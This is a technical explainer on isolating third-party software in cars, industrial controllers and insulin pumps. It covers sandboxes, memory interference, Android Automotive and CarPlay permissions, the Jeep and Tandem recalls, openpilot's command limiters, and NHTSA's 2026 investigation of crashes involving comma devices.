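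## Isolating apps: sandboxing in cars, medical devices and industrial controllers

New software requires retesting only the parts it can affect. If a music app cannot affect the brakes, every braking test remains valid, even if the app is badly written. People who hold the middle position would therefore let owners install outside software as long as the machine keeps it away from the parts that steer, brake, cut or deliver doses.

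Apps are usually isolated in a sandbox. The operating system or the hardware enforces the boundary, so unlike a promise in a developer agreement, a sandbox works even if the app is faulty or malicious.

### What a sandbox separates

Programs on one computer share its memory, processor, network connections and attached devices, so a sandbox has to divide all four.

Memory is the easiest resource to isolate. The processor checks every address an app uses against a table that only the operating system can edit, and it blocks any attempt to read or write elsewhere. The operating system also decides which program runs next, so it can put the control program first or cap an app at, say, a fifth of the available processor time. Network rules list the connections an app may open, so a weather app can fetch a forecast without having a route to the CAN bus. To control hardware such as a door lock or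 a motor, an app has to send a request to a trusted service, which passes it on only if the app has permission.

Engineers can build the boundary at several depths, and the deeper ones leave less for the two sides to share.

| Arrangement | What the app and the control software still share | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| App sandbox or container | Operating system core, processor chip, memory hardware | Phones, apps on industrial controllers |
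| Virtual machine (a software imitation of a separate computer) | Processor chip, memory hardware, the program that divides them | Car screens beside the instrument cluster |
| Separate computer | Only the messages between them, and sometimes the power supply | Steering and braking units, safety controllers |

### Why timing matters as much as access

*SP-IMPact* (2025), a study of interference between systems that share a chip, distinguishes spatial from temporal isolation. Spatial isolation keeps one system out of another's memory and processors. Temporal isolation keeps one system's work from disrupting another's timing. Giving each system a fixed part of the chip achieves spatial isolation. Temporal isolation is much harder because the systems still compete for main memory and the wiring that leads to it.

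In *H-MBR*, Oliveira, Costa and colleagues (2025) measured how much this competition can slow programs down. They split a four-core chip into two virtual machines. One used a single core to run Linux and a set of standard automotive test programs, and the other used the remaining three cores to write to memory continuously. Although neither machine could access the other's data, one memory-intensive program in the first machine took up to 2.3 times as long as it did alone.

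A delay of that size can make a machine dangerous. Every figure in the following example is invented except the 2.3. A controller positions the cutting head of a joinery's saw. Every 10 milliseconds, the control program reads the head's position and sets the motor's speed to 120 millimetres per second for each millimetre of error. The calculation takes 5 milliseconds, so half of each cycle is spare.

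If the head is 1 mm off target, it moves back at 120 mm per second for 10 milliseconds, covers 1.2 mm and ends 0.2 mm past the target. After the next correction the error is 0.04 mm, and it soon becomes too small to matter.

The owner now installs an app that records the saw's vibration and looks for signs of wear. The app runs in a sandbox and has no access to the control program or the motor, but it copies large blocks of data through the shared memory. The control program then takes 11.5 milliseconds, 2.3 times as long as before. It is still running when its next cycle should begin, so it waits for the one after. The motor gets a new speed every 20 milliseconds instead of every 10.

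This time the head moves back at 120 mm per second for 20 milliseconds and ends 1.4 mm past the target, further away than it started. The rule for each update is:

new error = old error × (1 − 120 × seconds between updates)

With 0.01 seconds between updates, each update multiplies the error by −0.2, so the error shrinks toward zero. With 0.02 seconds, the multiplier is −1.4 and the error grows, leaving the head almost 29 mm from where it should be after ten updates (0.2 seconds). These calculations leave out the few milliseconds between reading the position and changing the speed. Including this delay changes the figures, but the head still settles in the first case and swings ever wider in the second.

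Engineers usually leave more margin than this, and Oliveira and colleagues designed their test to cause heavy interference. But the example shows why a list of permissions is not enough, since the app did nothing that its permissions forbade.

*H-MBR* addresses the interference with a budget that limits how many times each virtual machine may use the memory per period. When a core has used up its share, it sits idle until the next period begins. With strict budgets, the slowdown of the critical program disappeared, but the other software generally ran slower. A budget of 500 let the memory-writing machine do 2.2 times as much work as a budget of 25, but it also left more room for interference. Resetting the budget every microsecond slowed that machine by 14.3%, and resetting it every 10 microseconds slowed it by less than 1%.

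Many controllers also have a watchdog, a timer that stops the machine when a cycle overruns. This works for a saw, but a car at motorway speed can't simply stop, so it also needs a fallback.

### Apps on a car's screen

Outside apps appear on a car's screen in two ways. Android Automotive OS, a version of Google's Android that runs in the car, lets the owner install apps on the car. With Android Auto and Apple's CarPlay, the apps run on the owner's phone and the car's screen displays them.

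All three systems accept only certain types of app. Android Developers, Google's documentation site, lists navigation, audio, weather, parking and charging apps for both Android systems, as well as apps that control home devices such as garage doors. Games and web browsers work only while the car is parked, and video apps are mainly for parked cars too. While the car is moving, Android Automotive also blocks sideloaded apps, which come from outside the official store. These rules protect the driver's attention, which is sensible because a non-malicious app is probably more likely to cause a crash by distracting the driver than by interfering with the brakes.

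A separate set of rules protects the car's functions. An app that needs the car's speed calls a fixed function in a trusted service instead of reading the CAN bus directly. The service checks the app's permission and passes the request to the vehicle hardware abstraction layer, the part of Android that communicates with the car's networks. According to Android Open Source Project's *Vehicle system isolation*, the service's functions do not accept arbitrary data, and the lower layer checks that each message is of an approved type. That layer can also cap the number of messages to stop a malicious app from flooding the CAN bus, much as Oliveira and colleagues' budget protects a chip's memory.

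The permissions come in three levels. The examples are from Android Developers' *Car*, the platform's reference page for these functions.

| Level | Who can have it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Any app that declares it | Outside temperature |
| Dangerous | Any app, if the user agrees | Speed, tyre pressure, steering angle, brake and pedal readings |
| Signature or privileged | Apps that the carmaker signed or built into the system | Doors, windows, heating, airbags, driver-assistance and driver-monitoring settings |

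With consent, an app from the store can read a good deal about how somebody drives, but it can control almost nothing. The owner cannot grant or refuse the top permission level, because Android offers no consent screen for it.

Safety does not explain every restriction at that level. Controlling the glove box requires the same kind of permission as controlling the airbags. Some cases in between are harder to judge, such as windows, which can trap a child's fingers. But a supporter of owner control could fairly ask why a car's owner may not let an independent app run the heating. Pressure to open the boundary also comes from inside the industry. COVESA's *Android Vehicle Data Requirements*, a working list from an association of carmakers and suppliers, calls for store apps to be able to use every vehicle property in its shared catalogue.

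Driver-assistance settings bring the screen's software close to the driving functions. Since Android 14, the platform has defined switches for automatic emergency braking and lane centring, and commands that activate cruise control, according to the Android Open Source Project's *ADAS vehicle properties*. Each carmaker may make the on-off switches read-only. If it doesn't, software on the screen's computer can turn emergency braking off. That software still can't press the brake pedal or choose a steering angle, because a command to lane centring only activates or deactivates it.

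Trusted apps can also do damage by accident. The Android Open Source Project's *Vendor properties* warns carmakers that frequently sending large amounts of data through their custom functions can slow access to the entire vehicle network.

### Phones, chatbots and shared routes

A CarPlay app has even less contact with the car. It chooses from ready-made screen layouts, and the iPhone's operating system draws them and handles the connection, as Apple's *Rev up your CarPlay app* (2026) explains. According to Apple's developer page *CarPlay*, drivers can control car features through apps that the carmaker publishes. CarPlay Ultra, a newer version that fills all of the driver's screens, still leaves the driving features to the car's own system.

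Apple kept to this when it admitted AI chatbots to CarPlay in early 2026. MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Brings CarPlay Support for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026) reported that the chatbots can answer spoken questions but cannot control the vehicle. Apple reviews each app before it appears and limits it to three levels of screens, according to AppleInsider's *AI agents are coming to CarPlay, but they're not getting the keys* (2026). In June, Apple showed developers how a voice app could offer a button that starts navigation or places a call, so the limits on phone functions are looser than those on vehicle functions.

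The same software release added route sharing, which lets a navigation app on the phone send its planned route to the car as a series of map coordinates. Some driver-assistance systems can use the route to make automatic lane changes. The driver approves route sharing once for each car, but that approval covers every navigation app on the phone.

Such an app never sends a steering command, but a bad route could lead the car to change lanes for an exit the driver did not want. The car should still use its own sensors to check that the next lane is free, so the likely result is a wrong turn, not a collision. But a sandbox that blocks commands does not check whether the data it lets through is correct. If drivers could approve each app separately, they could at least allow routes from a trusted map app and refuse the rest.

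### Several systems on one chip

Carmakers traditionally kept the screen and the driving functions apart by putting them on different computers. A cheap way to preserve this separation is to run real-time functions on a small automotive chip and entertainment on a phone-grade one. Many manufacturers now want to combine systems on one powerful chip instead, which saves space, weight, power and money.

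Virtual machines then have to keep the systems separate. The Android Open Source Project describes Android running in one virtual machine beside another that runs the instrument cluster or the driver-assistance system. QNX, which supplies operating systems for cars, has a design in which Android apps run in a virtual machine while the instrument cluster runs directly on the main system. QNX considers the risk small because a cluster only displays information and gives an attacker little to exploit. It also tells customers that a safety-certified product needs a certified edition of the QNX hypervisor, the program that divides the chip among virtual machines. A carmaker's statement that it uses virtual machines therefore doesn't show that the separation is good enough for safety.

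In March 2026 Google announced a version of Android for what its *Connecting your car beyond the dashboard* calls the "non-safety parts of vehicles". According to *Beyond Infotainment* on the Android Developers Blog, it can run seat motors, mirrors, cameras, lighting, climate control and instrument clusters, either under a hypervisor or directly on the hardware. Renault planned to start building an electric van with this version in late 2026.

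The line between safety and non-safety functions is hard to draw. A seat that slides backwards on a motorway can take the driver's feet off the pedals, and a warning light that fails to come on can hide a brake fault. Android Open Source Project describes a dedicated way of drawing warning lights that starts early, and a safety monitor that carmakers can adapt.

These functions give store apps no new powers, because the carmaker's own software runs them. But they increase the damage an app could do if it escaped its sandbox.

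### The Jeep recall

In some 2015 Jeeps, the radio could affect the brakes, though it had no reason to. Two researchers took control of one of these Jeeps from miles away and reached its engine, transmission and brakes through the dashboard unit, according to SC Magazine's *NHTSA closes investigation into Fiat Chrysler vehicle hack* (2016).

FCA US put the number of affected vehicles at 1,416,903 in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), including Ram pickups and Dodge and Chrysler cars as well as Jeeps. The company released a software update on 16 July 2015, and on 22 July the mobile network provider blocked long-range access to the vehicles. The recall followed a day later. FCA US mailed owners a USB drive with the new software, which they could install themselves or have a dealer install for free. The company did not concede that the weakness was legally a defect.

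NHTSA had no crashes or injuries on file when it opened its inquiry on 24 July, according to its *ODI Resume* (2015). It later looked into 30 complaints from owners who believed somebody had hacked their cars, but could not confirm any of them. It also did not find the weakness in units the same supplier had sold to other companies.

The network block protected every car on the network at once, without any action by their owners. FCA US said the only owners still at risk were the roughly 3% who paid for a mobile hotspot, and only from within about 30 metres. The software update took much longer to spread. According to FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), three quarters of the vehicles had it by the end of April 2016, and 98.6% by July 2017.

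The case weakens the middle position, because a boundary that a large carmaker had built and sold did not hold. It also does little to support manufacturer control, since no owner had installed anything and the company responsible for testing the whole car had missed the problem. It does support outside testing of the boundary, because two independent researchers found the problem.

### Apps beside an industrial control program

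Phoenix Contact, Bosch Rexroth, WAGO and others now sell industrial controllers that let owners run apps alongside the program that operates the machine. These apps typically chart a workshop's output, track its energy use or predict when a bearing will wear out.

These programs often come in containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs, and the operating system gives it a private view of the computer and can cap its memory and processor time. Containers use few enough resources to run on a small controller, but they all share one operating system kernel, so a fault in the kernel can affect everything on the device. Giving the control program top priority and its own processor core helps a great deal, but programs can still compete for memory, as in the saw example.

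Most of these apps only need to read data. An app that can also write data may be able to affect the machine even from inside a container. If the saw's control program takes its target speed from a stored value, an app with permission to change that value can change the saw's speed without modifying the program. It therefore makes sense to grant write access one value at a time.

For hazards that can maim someone, factories normally add a second controller, called a safety controller, that monitors the emergency stop, the guard doors and the light curtain, a row of light beams in front of the saw blade. Two processors inside it typically compute the same result and compare answers. If the answers differ, or a hand breaks a beam, the controller cuts power to the motor. The saw would therefore stop when somebody reached in, even if an app were making the cutting head swing wildly.

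The protection is strong because the safety controller does not rely on the ordinary one. The protection also depends on the machine having a safe state, which for a saw means being stopped. Some newer products put both controllers in one box and separate them with certified software, which saves money but makes them less independent.

Separation has failed in industry as well. In 2017 attackers got into the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, and no injuries were reported.

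IEC 62443, an international series of standards for securing industrial control systems, extends the same idea to the network. The owner groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and identifies all connections between zones, called conduits. Safety equipment goes into a separate zone. Each zone gets a target security level from 1 (protection against accidental or casual misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources).

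In the joinery, the saw's controller and its app could form one zone, the safety controller another and the office computers a third. The conduit to the office could carry vibration readings out and allow no commands back in. In a small business, the contractor who installed the saw will probably have to draw up this plan and keep it current. If that contractor later adds a remote-support connection without recording it, nobody will have assessed its risk.

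### Insulin apps and the phones they run on

A phone is an awkward part of a medical system because its owner also uses it for everything else and its maker updates the operating system for reasons unrelated to insulin. The operating system controls whether an app can keep running in the background, when it restarts and how it can use Bluetooth.

The US company Tandem Diabetes Care makes the t:slim X2 insulin pump and a companion phone app, t:connect. The automatic dosing program runs on the pump, while the app displays the pump's readings, uploads data and, on compatible phones, lets the wearer order or cancel a mealtime dose. The available functions depend on the phone's model and operating system and on the pump's software (Tandem Diabetes Care, 2024). Important pump alerts reach the phone only if the app is active or running in the background, so the company tells users to rely on the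 pump when the phone is incompatible or loses its connection.

On 12 February 2024, Tandem released version 2.7 of its t:connect app for iPhones. According to FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*, the app could crash, and iOS would then automatically relaunch it. Repeated crashes and relaunches caused constant Bluetooth traffic, which drained the pump's battery. When the battery runs out, the pump shuts down and stops delivering insulin, which can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening condition.

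FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:connect mobile app* (2024) lists a 510(k) number, which means the agency cleared the app as substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. This route is less demanding than full approval, though people often describe such apps as FDA-approved. The FDA attributed the fault behind the recall to a change in the software's design. The recall covered 85,863 copies of the app and received the agency's most serious classification.

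The FDA had counted 224 reported injuries and no deaths as of 15 April 2024. In August, Tandem reported 107 confirmed adverse events, including two hospitalisations and no deaths. Tandem counted only cases with confirmed high blood sugar or a need for medical treatment, which probably explains much of the gap. The FDA's count comes to about one reported injury for every 380 copies of the app. This is a rough guide to the risk, since some injuries go unreported and some reported injuries may have had other causes. Tandem knew of only one injury when it first wrote to customers in March, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Tandem Diabetes Care's iPhone app recall*.

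Tandem offered version 2.7.1 in March, but it did not fix the problem for everyone. Version 2.8.2 followed on 20 August, and in October the company told users to delete and reinstall the app.

The app ordered no false dose and altered nothing on the pump, so it stayed within the usual limits of a sandbox. But the phone could use up the pump's battery, and apparently nothing in the pump limited how much. A cap on how often the pump answers the phone, like Android's cap on messages to the CAN bus, would probably have contained the fault. Because the app and the pump came from the same company, the recall is evidence that a manufacturer can miss problems between its own app and another company's operating system, not that outside developers are more dangerous than manufacturers.

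Isolation offers much less protection when an app's job is dosing, because a phone app such as CamAPS FX or AndroidAPS has to be able to command the pump. A sandbox can still stop a game on the same phone from reading or changing the dosing app's data. If the phone dies, the pump can return to the wearer's normal schedule, as it does when one of OpenAPS's half-hour adjustments runs out. The same problem arises with openpilot, which has to steer the car. An Android Automotive app may read the steering angle if the driver agrees, but no permission open to outside developers lets it turn the wheels. For software that has to steer or dose, the car or pump itself needs to limit which commands it will carry out.

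## Limits on what outside software can command

For software that has to steer a car or dose a patient, people who hold the middle position rely on a command limiter, a separate component between the outside program and the actuator that checks every command. The limiter can be short enough for one engineer to read, and it can stay the same even if a driving program is enormous and changes every few weeks. Engineers then need to show that the limiter never lets a dangerous command through, which is far easier than showing that a neural network never makes a mistake.

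### The rule

A typical limiter checks how large a command is and how fast it is changing. Call the requested command u, the last command that went out p, the largest permitted command M and the largest permitted change between two messages R. The command passes if

|u| ≤ M and |u − p| ≤ R

The vertical bars mean absolute value, so the limits are the same for left and right. When a command breaks either condition, the limiter can trim it to the nearest value that meets both, or refuse it and send nothing.

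Suppose, using invented figures, that a car limits steering force to 300 units and lets each message raise it by at most 5. The driving program sends 100 messages a second. While the car is travelling straight with no steering force applied, the program mistakes a line of road tar for a lane marking and requests 900 units to the left. A limiter that trims excessive requests sends 5, then 10, then 15, and the force reaches 300 after 60 messages, or 0.6 seconds. If the driver feels the pull and brakes after 0.3 seconds, the force has reached only 150, and the limiter then blocks every steering command until the driver switches the system back on.

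A limiter that rejects any command over the limit would send nothing. It is simpler to build and test, and it gives the better result on a straight road. It could do worse in a bend, because one bad calculation would remove steering force that the car still needed.

A limiter of this kind cannot detect a wrong command of ordinary size. Many bends need 200 units, so a request for 200 in the wrong direction also gets through after the same gradual build-up. The designer therefore has to choose M and R so that a driver can recover from the worst command that passes.

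### openpilot's safety model

comma built openpilot around this idea. *Safety*, a page of its documentation, sets two main requirements. The driver must be able to take back control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a post on comma's blog, adds that the driver must always be paying attention, which is the job of the driver-monitoring camera.

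A small processor between the driving computer and the car's network enforces the first two. It records whether openpilot may control the car, granting permission when the driver turns on cruise control and withdrawing it when the driver cancels or brakes. According to *opendbc*, the documentation for comma's car-interface code, the processor sends nothing after startup until the software selects a safety mode.

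comma has since relaxed one of these rules. In 2018 its developer guidance required that pressing either pedal return full control, but *Safety* now mentions only the brake pedal and the cancel button. The blog post had already described an option to keep the system engaged while the driver presses the accelerator, and pointed out that GM's Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot allow the same.

For steering, comma follows an international standard for lane-keeping systems, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*. It calculates that a steering command at the limit would take 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre sideways. The standard gives example limits of 3 metres per second squared for sideways acceleration and 5 metres per second cubed for the rate at which it builds up. A car would move a metre in 0.8 seconds if it reached full sideways acceleration at once, and in 1.1 seconds if the acceleration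 built up at the permitted rate, so comma's figure falls between the two.

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so the worst permitted steering error would take it over the line in a little less than 0.9 seconds. A driver with both hands on the wheel has a fair chance of correcting that in time, but a driver whose hands are in their lap needs longer. The company comma promotes its product with the phrase "hands free driving for the car you already have", which Lambert found quoted in NHTSA's file.

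openpilot's published code also caps acceleration at 2 metres per second squared and braking at 3.5. These caps matter on cars where openpilot controls speed. On the others, the factory cruise control does the braking under its own limits.

The car's own firmware provides a second check on each request, because comma tells developers to use only the messages that the carmaker designed for driver assistance. The company then tested how the car responded to deliberately bad commands and added further limits of its own.

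comma holds the safety code to a stricter standard than the rest of openpilot. It runs automated tests for every supported car variant, and every line of the code must run in at least one test. It also checks the code against MISRA C, a set of programming rules that the car industry uses. Tests like these can show that the code enforces a limit of 3.5. They can't show that 3.5 is the right limit.

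The blog post concludes that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network, so people should feel free to change the driving model, the screens, the tuning and even the sensors, provided that they leave the safety code and driver monitoring alone. Engineers use "functional safety" only for hazards that malfunctions cause, such as a steering command that sticks. The conclusion therefore does not cover cases where the neural network fails to recognise a parked lorry while every component is working normally.

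### What comma requires of forks

comma publishes conditions meant to stop forks from dropping these limits. A fork must not disable or weaken driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering, braking and acceleration. Developers who change the safety code may not use the openpilot name. They must also keep the full set of safety tests, pass all of them and add tests for whatever they changed. comma bans developers who break these rules, and their users, from its servers.

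At least one fork, sunnypilot, has a more detailed policy. Its *Prohibited Safety Modifications* adopts comma's policy and lists changes that sunnypilot's official versions do not allow. The list includes any change that stops the brake pedal from switching off speed control, and any that makes speed control switch back on when the driver releases the brake. The second change could surprise a driver who had just braked for a hazard the system missed.

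comma cannot be sure that everyone complies. As 汽车商业评论 points out, publishing the rules does not mean that each device follows them. The ban is also a weak penalty, because the driving program runs on the device in the car. A banned user loses comma's online services and can presumably go on driving with the same software.

### Insulin caps and the pump's schedule

The OpenAPS dosing program caps the background insulin rate, reducing any higher rate to the maximum it allows. The pump has its own maximum and ignores any command above it.

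The original program does not order single doses because, according to OpenAPS, pumps limit the size of a dose but generally not how often doses can be given. A temporary background rate is safe to repeat, since sending the command again leaves the rate unchanged and only extends it slightly.

Excess doses can still add up when each command is checked separately. Suppose a wearer has a scheduled rate of 0.5 units of insulin an hour and a cap of 2 units an hour. In one half-hour adjustment, the program can add at most 0.75 units. If a unit lowers this person's glucose by 40 mg/dL, the worst error eventually lowers it by 30 mg/dL, which is manageable. A fault that kept renewing the same command for three hours would add 4.5 units, enough to lower glucose by 180 mg/dL. The wearer can offset that by eating sugar, but only while awake, and Dana Lewis started the project because her alarm could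 not wake her.

A ceiling on the extra insulin that may be active in the body at any time protects better against accumulation. The default is zero, so a new system mostly reduces insulin ahead of a predicted low and adds none to treat high glucose. Users raise the ceiling themselves.

This ceiling depends on an accurate count of the insulin already delivered. The later version of OpenAPS, which gives small automatic doses, therefore checks the pump's history and reservoir level, then checks the reservoir again immediately before dosing. It also sets the background rate to zero for long enough to offset the dose if the meal turns out smaller than expected. Each dose is at most a third of the insulin the program calculates the wearer needs, so two controllers that dosed at the same moment by mistake would give no more than two thirds of it.

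The right cap varies widely between people. AndroidAPS's *OpenAPS features* lists maximum rates of 2 units an hour for a child, 5 for a teenager, 10 for most adults, 12 for an insulin-resistant adult and 25 in pregnancy. The user has to choose the right category in the app. A parent who left it on "adult" would raise a child's maximum from 2 to 10, unless the pump's own setting was lower. AndroidAPS advises users to set the same maximum in the app and on the pump.

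When information is missing or contradictory, OpenAPS falls back on the pump's normal schedule, which the wearer and their care team set up beforehand. The temporary insulin rates it sets expire automatically, so the pump also returns to that schedule if the controller fails completely.

### The same design in aircraft

Aviation engineers have a formal version of this approach, called run-time assurance. The international standards body ASTM describes it for drones in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). A complex function, such as a neural network that nobody can certify by the usual methods, flies the aircraft. An input manager checks the incoming data. If a safety monitor detects misbehaviour, a switch hands control to a recovery function, a simpler program that engineers have tested thoroughly.

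The idea predates the standard. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to work on industrial and flight control from 1998 and 2001, whose motto was "using simplicity to control complexity". One advantage is that a designer can upgrade the complex function without repeating most of the certification, and comma offers the same advantage to people who write forks.

The best-known example is the ground-collision system on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters, in which the untrusted part is the pilot rather than software. It leaves the pilot in control until a crash is imminent, then takes over, flies the aircraft away from the ground and returns control.

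ASTM's standard is stricter than openpilot's model in two respects. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor, the switch and the recovery function must all meet the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed by itself. The designer must also work out the system's coverage:

coverage = situations that a monitor can detect ∩ situations that a recovery function can handle

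The symbol ∩ means that a situation counts only if it belongs to both groups. The standard forbids using the system in any other situation, and advises against treating run-time assurance as a remedy for a badly designed complex function.

OpenAPS fits this scheme fairly well, with the pump's schedule as its recovery function, although most of its checks are inside the dosing program and not in a separate component. openpilot fits it for excessive steering, since the limiter detects the command and blocks it. The limiter cannot detect a stopped car ahead, because it receives commands and some readings from the car but does not analyse the camera images. In that situation, the driver is the only monitor and the only recovery function.

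ASTM allows a person to fill the recovery role. In one of its examples, an automatic recovery function is the first backup for a machine-learning autopilot, and the pilot is the second. openpilot and many factory Level 2 systems have no automatic recovery function. In a report on Ford's factory system, the NTSB (2026) listed the limitations of driver monitoring among its safety concerns.

### A limiter cannot supply a missing command

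The main weakness of command limiters is that they act only on commands that are too strong. A program that fails to detect a stopped lorry sends no braking command, and zero braking is always within the limits. The five crashes that NHTSA began examining in September 2026 all involved stopped or slow vehicles, according to Lambert.

comma acknowledges the gap. *Limitations*, another page of its documentation, lists stationary vehicles in the same lane among the things that can defeat openpilot's cruise control. It also lists the case where the car ahead changes lane and reveals a stopped one, and situations that need abrupt braking. Factory systems share the problem. Polestar, a maker of electric cars, warns drivers that at high speed its adaptive cruise control can misread a stationary queue and not slow down at all.

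A limiter can also prevent a program from braking hard enough when it does see a hazard. At 80 mph, or 35.8 metres per second, a car braking at openpilot's limit of 3.5 metres per second squared needs about 183 metres to stop, even ignoring any delay before the brakes act. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared, roughly what good tyres can manage on a dry road, needs about 80 metres. After those 80 metres, the car braking at openpilot's limit is still travelling at about 60 mph.

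The limit on how fast a command may change lengthens the stopping distance. *hyundai longitudinal tuning*, a set of notes from the openpilot fork batpilot, gives the limit in the adaptive cruise control standard as 2.5 metres per second squared of added braking each second, at speeds above 20 metres per second. At that rate the car takes 1.4 seconds to reach its full permitted braking, and the stopping distance grows to about 208 metres.

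Raising the cap would shorten these distances, but it would also make the program brake harder when it is wrong. *Limitations* warns that openpilot may occasionally brake when there is no need. On a busy motorway, needless braking at 3.5 metres per second squared is unpleasant, but at 8 the car behind may not stop in time. The cap makes sense for a program that sometimes brakes unnecessarily and has an attentive driver who can brake harder.

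Emergency braking systems allow hard braking only when the evidence of an obstacle is strong, and often only at the last moment. *opendbc* lists automatic emergency braking as one of comma's longer-term goals. Until comma adds it, a car running openpilot depends on its factory emergency braking, if it has any and openpilot has left it working.

### When doing nothing is safe

comma's blog post tells developers that in a Level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option". As a rule about responsibility this is consistent, since the driver is supposed to be driving throughout. As a description of a moving car it is wrong. At 80 mph, five seconds of doing nothing takes a car about 180 metres down the road.

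A pump wearer can usually tolerate a temporary stop in insulin delivery. If a program wrongly stops a background flow of 1 unit an hour for thirty minutes, the wearer misses half a unit and, at the sensitivity used above, ends up about 20 mg/dL higher than they would have been. The next reading arrives within five minutes, so the program has several chances to correct the mistake. A stop of many hours can lead to ketoacidosis, the condition that made the Tandem app's battery fault dangerous, but the wearer has time to notice. The pump's schedule is a better default than no insulin.

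A car has no comparable schedule to return to. If the steering assistance drops out at 30 metres per second on a bend with a radius of 500 metres, and the wheels straighten, the car will be 0.9 metres off course after one second and 3.6 metres, a full lane, after two. Braking to a halt in a motorway lane creates an obstacle for the traffic behind, but continuing at the same speed with an unresponsive driver is worse.

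汽车商业评论 notes that if openpilot controls both steering and speed, it may be able to slow the car when the driver doesn't respond. On cars where it only steers, it can do little except warn the driver or disengage, and disengaging at speed may itself be dangerous.

An automatic recovery function for driving would have to find a safe place to stop and get there through traffic. To do that, it would have to perceive the road, but the limiter was meant to remove the need to trust that ability. The F-16's system has an easier task, because hills do not move and the aircraft can nearly always avoid them by climbing.

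### Who can remove the limits

The middle position requires a limiter that the outside software cannot alter. How well a device meets this requirement depends on where the limiter is.

| Where the limit is | Examples | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the program that drives or doses | OpenAPS's dose caps, AndroidAPS's maximum rates | Anyone who edits their own copy |
| In a separate component that comes with the outside software | openpilot's limits on steering and braking | comma, fork developers, and owners who install a modified version |
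| In the machine's own firmware | A pump's maximum rate, a car's checks on steering requests | Usually only the manufacturer, though wearers can adjust some pump settings |

openpilot's limiter is therefore good protection against mistakes, including mistakes by fork developers who leave it alone. It offers bystanders much less protection against an owner who wants it gone. The car's own checks would remain in that case, but the carmaker chose them for its own driver-assistance system and seldom publishes them, so nobody outside the company can say how much they would catch.

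One remedy is to let people read the limiter but not replace it. comma could keep publishing the safety code and its tests but make its devices accept only signed versions of the code. Owners could still change everything else, and the public would have a firmer assurance than a ban from comma's servers provides.

This would make the project less open. According to *opendbc*, volunteers do most of the work of supporting new cars, comma does the final safety checks, and a new make of car generally needs new safety code. The volunteers would need unlocked devices for development, and comma would have to decide who got them. If comma went out of business, nobody could correct the limiters that owners already had, unless comma had arranged for someone else to take over the signing key.

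## Crashes and other harm linked to modified driving software

Limits on steering and braking commands don't help when driving software never sends a braking command. In each of the five crashes that NHTSA is examining, a car with a comma device hit a stopped or slow-moving vehicle in its own lane. These crashes are the main official evidence of harm from driving software that owners installed themselves, and much about them is still unknown.

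### NHTSA's investigation of comma

On 21 September 2026, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation opened Preliminary Evaluation PE26007. It covers about 30,000 devices from comma's last three generations (the comma three, 3X and four) and the openpilot software they run. Of the five crashes under investigation, two killed a total of three people and four injured another 11, some of them seriously. According to Lambert, the agency learned of the crashes from mandatory company reports, a consumer complaint and police.

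A preliminary evaluation is the first formal stage of a US defect investigation. Investigators collect crash data and test results, then either close the case or move it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that often comes before a recall. Opening an evaluation does not mean investigators have found the product defective.

NHTSA's early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". The same document quotes comma's advertising, including the claim that openpilot can drive for hours without intervention, although comma tells drivers in its small print to stay alert throughout. NHTSA will also examine the safeguards meant to keep the cars safe, according to Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths*. The agency could therefore find that comma did too little to keep drivers watching the road,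 even if it accepts that cameras sometimes miss a stopped car.

The Louisiana crash has the fullest public record. It happened on Interstate 10 in Ascension Parish, shortly before 8:30 p.m. on 1 February 2026. Louisiana State Police's *Two Killed in Ascension Parish Crash on Interstate 10* (2026) reports that a 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit the back of an empty, marked police car, which was stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on while officers dealt with another crash. The two people in the Toyota's back seats died, although both were wearing seat belts.

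comma told NHTSA that the device in the Toyota appeared to have been running third-party software. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, named the software as FrogPilot, a fork of openpilot. In August 2026 police arrested the driver on two counts of vehicular homicide, alleging that he had been driving while high on MDMA, as WBRZ's *Washington man accused of driving high on MDMA during fatal Ascension Parish* (2026) reported. That is an allegation, not a conviction. If it is true, the person responsible for noticing the police car was badly placed to do so, and might have hit it in an ordinary car too.

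In September 2025, a 2020 Honda Accord travelling at about 82 mph hit the vehicle ahead of it on a Missouri highway, causing serious injuries. According to police and court documents that Honda cited, the driver had set the cruise control to 80 mph and then fallen asleep. 汽车商业评论 asks why driver monitoring did not stop the car from continuing at that speed. Investigators need to learn whether the monitoring was on, whether it detected that the driver was not watching the road, what warnings it gave, and what the system did when the driver did not respond.

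In the Utah crash, in July 2026, a 2021 Toyota Corolla hit a stopped car near the town of Mona at about 56 mph. A car braking at openpilot's limit needs about 90 metres to stop from that speed. On a straight, clear road, a failure to recognise the stopped car would therefore explain the crash, but the braking limit alone would not.

Less is public about the other two crashes. Lambert found four of the five crash reports in NHTSA's public data, and only the Louisiana crash was fatal among those four. The missing report is therefore probably the one on the second fatal crash, which killed one person.

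### What investigators have not established

NHTSA has confirmed that the comma system was "on or engaged" in several of the crashes. A device that is on may just be recording while a person drives, and on some models the factory cruise control handles braking even when the device is engaged. If a car of that type failed to slow for a stopped vehicle, the carmaker's software might be at fault.

The software version matters just as much. NHTSA has said that some of the crashes, including at least one of the fatal ones, may have involved forks. An error in code that a fork's developer added affects only that fork's users, but an error in the neural network the fork took from openpilot affects every comma customer running that network. comma requires forks to keep driver monitoring and the command limits, but somebody still has to check the code on the device in each crashed car.

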